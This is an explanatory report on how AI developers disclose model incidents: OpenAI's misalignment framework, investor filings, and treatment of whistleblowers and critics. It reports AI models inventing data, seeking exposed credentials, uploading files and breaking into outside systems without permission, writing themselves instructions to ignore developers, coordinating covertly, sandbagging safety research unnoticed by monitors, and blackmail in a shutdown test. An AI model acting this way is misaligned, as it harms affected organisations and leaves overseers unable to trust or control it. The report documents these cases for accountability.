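OpenAI published the promised standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, along with six reports on earlier cases. The framework is voluntary and covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to public use. According to Hürriyet Daily News, an incident can qualify without causing harm or being part of a pattern. The wiki would clearly qualify, even though it fell outside most reporting laws.

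Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | No fixed limit |

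OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to give an affected organisation time to fix a flaw. An employee who thinks a case should be public can take it to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

The framework's weakness is that its slowest track sets no deadline for cases involving third parties, and the cases with the greatest consequences for outsiders usually involve them. OpenAI took about 20 business days to notify Australia after its security team recorded the Medicare breach. That is well over 12 business days, but the framework would have allowed it because the breach involved a third party and a complicated investigation. Some flexibility over publication makes sense while a victim repairs its system, but OpenAI could still have set a deadline for telling the victim.

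OpenAI also decides which cases qualify, which track they belong on and whether a legal reason for delay is good enough. Employees can appeal, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and disclosure would embarrass the company. OpenAI says it favours transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is, and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, outsiders can check only the cases that OpenAI chooses to publish.

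Its first six reports described these cases:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family put instructions to itself into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore its developer's messages.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, tried to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of its sources.
- A model looked online for access credentials that other people had exposed, and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures.
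- Models uploaded material to public file-hosting services in October 2025 and January 2026 without asking the user.
- Models in separate training samples used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers.
- A group of agents put a workbook on the public internet in April 2026, despite instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI cautioned that these six individual cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The oldest, from October, was at least 320 days old when it became public. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months, so either it found the October case long after it happened or that description is imprecise.

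OpenAI's announcement described six fairly mild cases. It left out the more serious Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to Australia six days earlier. OpenAI may have been giving the Australians time to secure the portal, but readers of the announcement had no way of knowing about the breach.

OpenAI's later record is mixed. It disclosed the 20 September incident within five or six days, and it was still publishing misalignment reports in early November, including an unflattering one about GPT-6 Astra. Researchers at the company had noticed Astra doing poor work on safety tasks, so they gave it coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities work. The company's monitors had not flagged most of the original sessions. thezvi covered the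 report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, expressing alarm at the result and praising OpenAI for publishing it.

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported no more than a third of the incidents.

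IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the larger number comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Some of the unpublished cases could still be under investigation, and OpenAI may have judged that others did not qualify. That judgment would need some justification, because the framework doesn't require harm. The state's claims are untested in court. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major developer has.

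Anthropic responded to its October findings mainly by changing its tests. According to Freedom Bunker, it cut off live internet access in internal evaluations until it could show that new monitoring would catch such behaviour, and it dropped or rebuilt several public benchmarks. These measures should reduce the number of incidents and the time Anthropic takes to detect them, but they don't set a deadline for disclosure. Anthropic took seven business days to notify the Philadelphia police and nine to publish, which would have met OpenAI's 12-day limit. Google's handling of the Gemini break-ins doesn't suggest a comparable routine, since it gave its public account after a reporter asked questions.

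### The reasons companies give for delay

OpenAI's most concrete reason for the delay is the quantity of data. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the review of past activity covered 50 petabytes, with AI systems flagging material for people to examine, The Straits Times reported. That is 50 million gigabytes, too much for people to read in full. The quantity is a good explanation for not finding the June breach until August, but not for the 29 days after the security team had recorded it. Lehane conceded that OpenAI should have been "a lot faster".

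Uncertainty about who caused an incident is a better reason for outsiders to delay disclosure than for a developer. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, eight days after the recovered activity ended, and that was probably the most complicated case in the table. A company may need several days to confirm that an entry in its logs matches a real event on someone else's server, but it can ask the server's owner, who has the rest of the evidence. Waiting to be certain before contacting the owner can make the event harder to confirm.

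Companies also cite the wishes of the affected organisations. Anthropic left out names partly for this reason, and OpenAI lets organisations choose whether it identifies them. Those wishes can justify leaving out names or publishing later, but not a delay in telling the organisation, which can't express a preference until it knows about the incident. Philadelphia and Australia both complained that they had heard too late.

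OpenAI attributed its silence about the DseWiki incident to the lack of a disclosure standard. That may explain why no one at the company felt obliged to publish, but OpenAI didn't need a standard to message the website's owner. Reuters' sources gave a simpler reason, that executives were busy with the consequences of the Hugging Face incident. Disclosing a second, similar incident would also have made the first look worse, though no public document shows that this influenced the decision.

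### Australia's inquiry and Singapore's request

Australia objected to the timing of the Medicare notice and to its form, an email to a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI conceded at the parliamentary inquiry that it had responded poorly, and it is working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal reporting protocols.

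Singapore reacted to the Australian case before it had a known case of its own. On 13 October its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" it had identified an incident. He did not commit to a number of days and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

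The promise depends on when OpenAI becomes confident, and only OpenAI can judge that. The company could argue that it met the same standard in the Medicare case, because it says it spent the weeks after 12 August checking the facts.

Lehane's defence was that some governments prefer a thorough analysis and others want to know as soon as the company does. He is probably right, but a company can satisfy both by sending a short warning first and the analysis later. The European code works this way, and OpenAI's framework allows for a first notice before an investigation ends. OpenAI could have sent Australia a two-sentence warning in mid-August and followed it with the fuller email of 10 September.

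## What investors are told

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish an account of what could go wrong, and investors can sue if that account misleads them. Once listed, the company must keep the account up to date. Alphabet and Meta have done this for years. Anthropic filed its first public account on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November.

### What securities law requires

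Companies describe their risks to investors in a section called *risk factors*, first in the prospectus (the document a company uses to sell its shares) and then in each annual report, or Form 10-K. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies must disclose their material risks there, including those from AI systems they build or use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, has declined to write separate ones for AI.

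Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is, how much it would cost the company, and how large the company is. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion can matter as much as a certain loss of $100 million. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. California's $1 million maximum fine is about 0.006% of that. For a company this large, an incident is likely to be material only if it leads to something more expensive, such as a long halt to training or the loss of major customers. If a model hacks another organisation, the harm to that organisation is material only if it also matters to the developer's investors.

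Companies report some events on a separate form, the 8-K, within four business days. Since 2023 these have included material cybersecurity incidents. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone the notice to protect national security or public safety.

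The cybersecurity rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so the duty to report falls on the company that was hacked, as it does under state breach-notification laws. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC build on this rule and define material AI incidents. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company has to correct for many customers. Even then, a break-in that cost the developer little might not qualify.

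### Warnings about things that have already happened

Securities law doesn't require companies to publish every material fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, but can use it to sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. One example is a warning that something could happen when it already has.

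Facebook, now Meta, learnt in 2015 that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For more than two years afterwards, it described misuse of user data in its filings only as something that might happen. The SEC charged it with misleading investors, and in 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge. In 2018 Alphabet found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed private profile data, but it then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over those reports.

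A company can often avoid this liability by changing a few words, for instance by writing that such events "have occurred and may occur again". The new wording corrects the false impression, but readers learn little from it about what happened.

Investors who sue over a misleading prospectus don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but those who sue over a misleading annual report usually have to prove intent or recklessness. A company going public therefore has good reason to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

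### How often incidents reach the filings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines the annual reports of more than 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether companies also tell investors about actual incidents. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and 8-K reports over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

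| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194.

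The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving unit. The first two rows include none of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or other harmful content and none of its 57 errors by generative AI.

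Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their results don't show that any company broke the law. An incident may have been immaterial, or the company may have disclosed it in a blog post or on an earnings call, neither of which they searched. They didn't judge whether any of the incidents was material, so the study doesn't show how many of the missing ones investors should have heard about. It also doesn't cover failures that never reached the press. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents.

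The row on legal consequences is the least reliable, because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications. Depending on how one resolves those cases, five to seven incidents received specific or legal disclosure. The overall pattern is more reliable, because Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed.

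Allmendinger and colleagues applied an easier test by checking only whether companies had warned at all of the type of harm involved in an incident. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk and had people check samples. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. In 950 of these, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only before.

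Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms that can cost them money. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data.

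Companies' warnings now cover more of the incidents that occur. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found. Neither study included OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

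If materiality fully explained the gap, companies might discuss harms to society in documents that aren't written for investors. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. The documents included every company's annual report, along with others such as AI policies and ethics principles. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk in any of these documents. Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

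Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts ranked concentration of power, racing between developers and dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, but almost no company acknowledged any of them. Materiality is unlikely to fully explain these omissions, since companies were free to discuss the risks in their policy documents.

### Anthropic's prospectus

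Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. The public saw a version almost five months later, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

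These figures show only how much Anthropic warned investors about. To judge how much information it gave them, one can compare particular warnings with what the company had published elsewhere.

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that models could "resist shutdown" and even use "blackmail" to keep themselves running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had described a test in which the model read fictional company emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair 84% of the time. The test was artificial and left the model few other options, so "could" is a fair description of the risk in ordinary use, but investors couldn't learn from that word how often the behaviour had appeared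 in testing.

Anthropic also warned that models could gain access to other organisations' systems. Its own models had already done so, and a purely hypothetical warning would have exposed the company to a claim like the one against Facebook. Anthropic avoided this by citing recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, Hindustan Times reports. It had announced the break-ins at three organisations in July, so investors could have learned of them without the filing.

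It treated misuse similarly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing cites a September 2025 case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets and broke into a few. Anthropic had published an account of the case in November 2025.

The filing was more informative about Anthropic's use of its models to develop new ones. Anthropic warned that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". It had covered the same work in its August Risk Report (Benzinga, 2026), where it said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's merged code and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in that last judgement than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

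The Risk Report gave investors a better idea than the filing did of how far AI self-improvement had gone, but the filing showed why Anthropic might not want to stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improvement. That gives it a commercial interest in one of the hazards it is responsible for monitoring.

Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had warned investors strongly enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the company's statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". thezvi thought Anthropic was still playing down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks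 to investors*, objected that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That objection is mainly to securities law, which requires companies to disclose the risks that investors face.

### Alphabet and Meta

In its annual report of 29 January 2026, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection means hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Allmendinger and colleagues classified this as a warning about a hypothetical risk and criticised Meta for adding AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had materialised.

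Meta warned investors in January only of a type of problem, then in August announced an actual event, its model's break-in. The January report wasn't necessarily misleading about the break-in, because Meta may not have known of it when it filed.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet had warned in its filings of 66% of its system failures before they happened, but of none of its harms to society. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot generated a message telling a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet disclosed both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The researchers found no matching risk in Alphabet's filings from before or after.

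Google has been a listed company since 2004, but it announced the Gemini break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. Alphabet may well have considered the break-ins immaterial, a judgment that would be easy to defend for a company of its size.

### What listing has added

Anthropic's filing helps readers judge how likely Anthropic is to slow down for safety. thezvi puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. NDTV Profit notes that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. A long pause in releases could therefore be very expensive. The filing also shows that the founders would decide whether to slow down. They jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them.

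Anthropic had already published much of the detail about its models' behaviour in system cards, Risk Reports and incident announcements. Once its shares are listed, it will have to keep its risk factors current, but the record of Alphabet and Meta suggests that it will seldom have to describe a particular incident in its filings.

Listing also lets investors who trade Anthropic's shares sue over a misleading system card or blog post if it affected the share price. Anthropic's lawyers could respond by checking safety claims more carefully, or by advising the company to make fewer of them.

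## Pressure on employees, researchers and critics

Lawyers at AI companies write the contracts that limit what staff may say, and some of what outsiders know about AI risk came from people who had worked under them. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it, according to a letter from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

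Other employees resign publicly. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Readers of such a letter learn that an insider is worried, but they can check little of what it says. The duty of confidentiality normally continues after employees leave, so people who resign tend to omit the test results and incidents that would support their warnings.

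Companies have several ways to keep risk information from becoming public. Confidentiality terms protect trade secrets, and broadly drafted ones cover nearly everything an employee sees at work. Non-disparagement terms forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret. Managers can refuse permission to publish research. A company can also use its terms of service or a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) against people who never worked there.

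### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation, she wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

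Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, which they can turn down. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they put existing pay at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though nearly $2 million was at stake. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of human-level AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

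Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but he admitted that the exit documents had allowed it. In the statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. The lack of enforcement is a weak defence, because the threat alone could keep people quiet.

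Vox then obtained some of the documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed papers containing the equity provisions, and that some departing staff had only a week to decide. The terms are documented and admitted, but Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, and what he knew about the terms is still in dispute.

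On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except for people whose agreements bound both sides.

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter in June called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to The Verge, they asked companies to promise not to use non-disparagement clauses, to provide a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, to let people raise concerns in public, and not to retaliate.

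In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that staff had to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, The Washington Post reported. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures. OpenAI's reversal in May had not settled the matter, because someone who is free to criticise a company may still be barred from taking its documents to a regulator.

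In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pressed OpenAI for proof that it had changed. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether the company followed such practices itself.

### Company rules since 2024

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Besides the appeal in its misalignment framework, it has an anonymous hotline.

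Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. That October the company added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clause exists.

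Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that ban retaliation against staff who report a suspected breach of the code or the law. Google's code also covers Google DeepMind's staff. xAI's 2025 risk management framework says that employees can report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. None of these three promises clearly covers an engineer who thinks that a lawful product is becoming dangerous but doesn't yet pose an imminent threat. Anthropic's wording comes closest to covering this case, but it only limits non-disparagement clauses and doesn't free staff from their duty of confidentiality.

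### Dismissals in 2026

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept a promise not to retaliate, because companies seldom have to explain dismissals publicly. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. The timing raises a suspicion of retaliation, but no public document supports that suspicion.

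On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story. Its security staff asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

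The researchers had been arguing inside the company against designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Balesni says he discussed a proposal on this with a board member and then, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, gave him a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

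OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company mentioned a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

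The researchers say they were given different reasons for being fired. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier and had opened a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the access was not a problem, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

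The dismissals are documented, but the leak and the retaliation are only alleged. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs. Anthropic gives METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, but it also tells those employees not to share model architectures with METR. However, a model's architecture partly determines whether people can read its reasoning, so a ban on discussing architectures with outsiders makes it difficult to consult them about the risk of unreadable reasoning.

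Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but employees might understandably be cautious when OpenAI hasn't said publicly which messages it considered unacceptable. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to keep an "open and transparent culture of dialogue" with outside safety researchers. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

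On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. Their letter also complained that OpenAI had left out two employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). According to The New York Times, the lawmakers' source, these employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast to keep launches on time. If the Times is right, the employees had raised the problem internally without success.

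### Research that staff say was held back

Employees can also find something important and fail to get it published, or even written down. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. In late 2021, weeks after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies of Instagram's effect on teenagers, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, and avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings.

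One of the four, Jason Sattizahn, said his manager had him delete a recording in which a teenager said that adults on Meta's platform had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under 10. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the overall story false and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in that division since the start of 2022.

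The documents show that Meta gave the advice, but not that it meant to hide harm to children. Privacy law may explain the deleted recording, but not the advice on wording, which could have left the company with weaker records of any violation it found. This would be closer to strategic ignorance than to concealment. The products were headsets, but a company could give the same advice to people who test AI models.

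The evidence about OpenAI's economic research is thinner. In December 2025 WIRED cited four unnamed sources who said that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI, had written to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Kwon replied in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it also had to build solutions. OpenAI said that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the scope of that work.

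Cunningham's message documents a conflict over the team's purpose. The stronger claim, that managers suppressed unfavourable results, rests on unnamed sources. A finished paper with a record of its rejection would be much better evidence.

Google DeepMind has also made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required more people to approve them. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks security research and said it routinely gives affected companies time to fix flaws first. An embargo on commercially useful methods is easy to justify, but the case is harder when the same paper also contains an unflattering result.

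### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI used the courts to seek critics' private messages in 2025, while it was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its move away from non-profit control. In August a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a three-person non-profit that was working on SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics.

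NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas. One was the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Kwon defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of litigation. Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

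The subpoenas are documented, but the intent to intimidate is only alleged. A question about Musk's money was relevant to the lawsuit, but a demand for messages about an unrelated safety bill is much harder to justify as relevant. Answering or contesting such a demand also takes time that a small group would otherwise spend on its work. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by speaking up.

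The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI stonewalled the state's subpoenas by responding mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. Companies often dispute how much they must hand over, so a judge's ruling on the demands would be more reliable than either side's description of them.

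### Outside researchers and safe harbours

Terms of service give a company power over outside researchers who test its products. A researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to ask it for that help, and most companies' terms forbid such requests. The company can then close the researcher's account, and researchers may also fear a lawsuit under computer-crime law.

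*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts. For example, the company could let universities or another independent body vouch for researchers in advance, and offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspends. More than 350 researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting the idea.

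A criminal could claim to be a researcher. The legal promise deals with this by depending on conduct, so someone who uses a flaw to steal data or sells the flaw to attackers gets no protection. Account protection is harder because a company has to act on a suspicious request before it knows what the person will do with the answer.

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this kind of research from the ban on bypassing technical protections. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and terms of service, which left the matter largely to the companies. Longpre and colleagues followed up in 2025 by proposing standard flaw reports and a centre to pass them on to every affected developer, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding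 software flaws, published a standard safe-harbour text, which protects researchers only at the AI companies that adopt it.

The researchers who found the messages on DseWiki didn't need one, because their search didn't involve OpenAI's products.

### What the law protects

SB 53 requires reports from companies and also protects some employees. It bans retaliation against covered employees for making certain disclosures, and bans contracts and policies that stop them from doing so. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief their directors and officers at least every three months.

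The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has sponsors from both parties but hasn't passed. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). OpenAI has called for whistleblower protections in federal law, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

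In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | Federal bill (not law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants |
| Subject | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breach of federal law, security lapse, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law |
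| Recipient | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or staff with power to investigate | Government or the company | The company or an authority |
| Going public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if earlier reports failed or danger is imminent |

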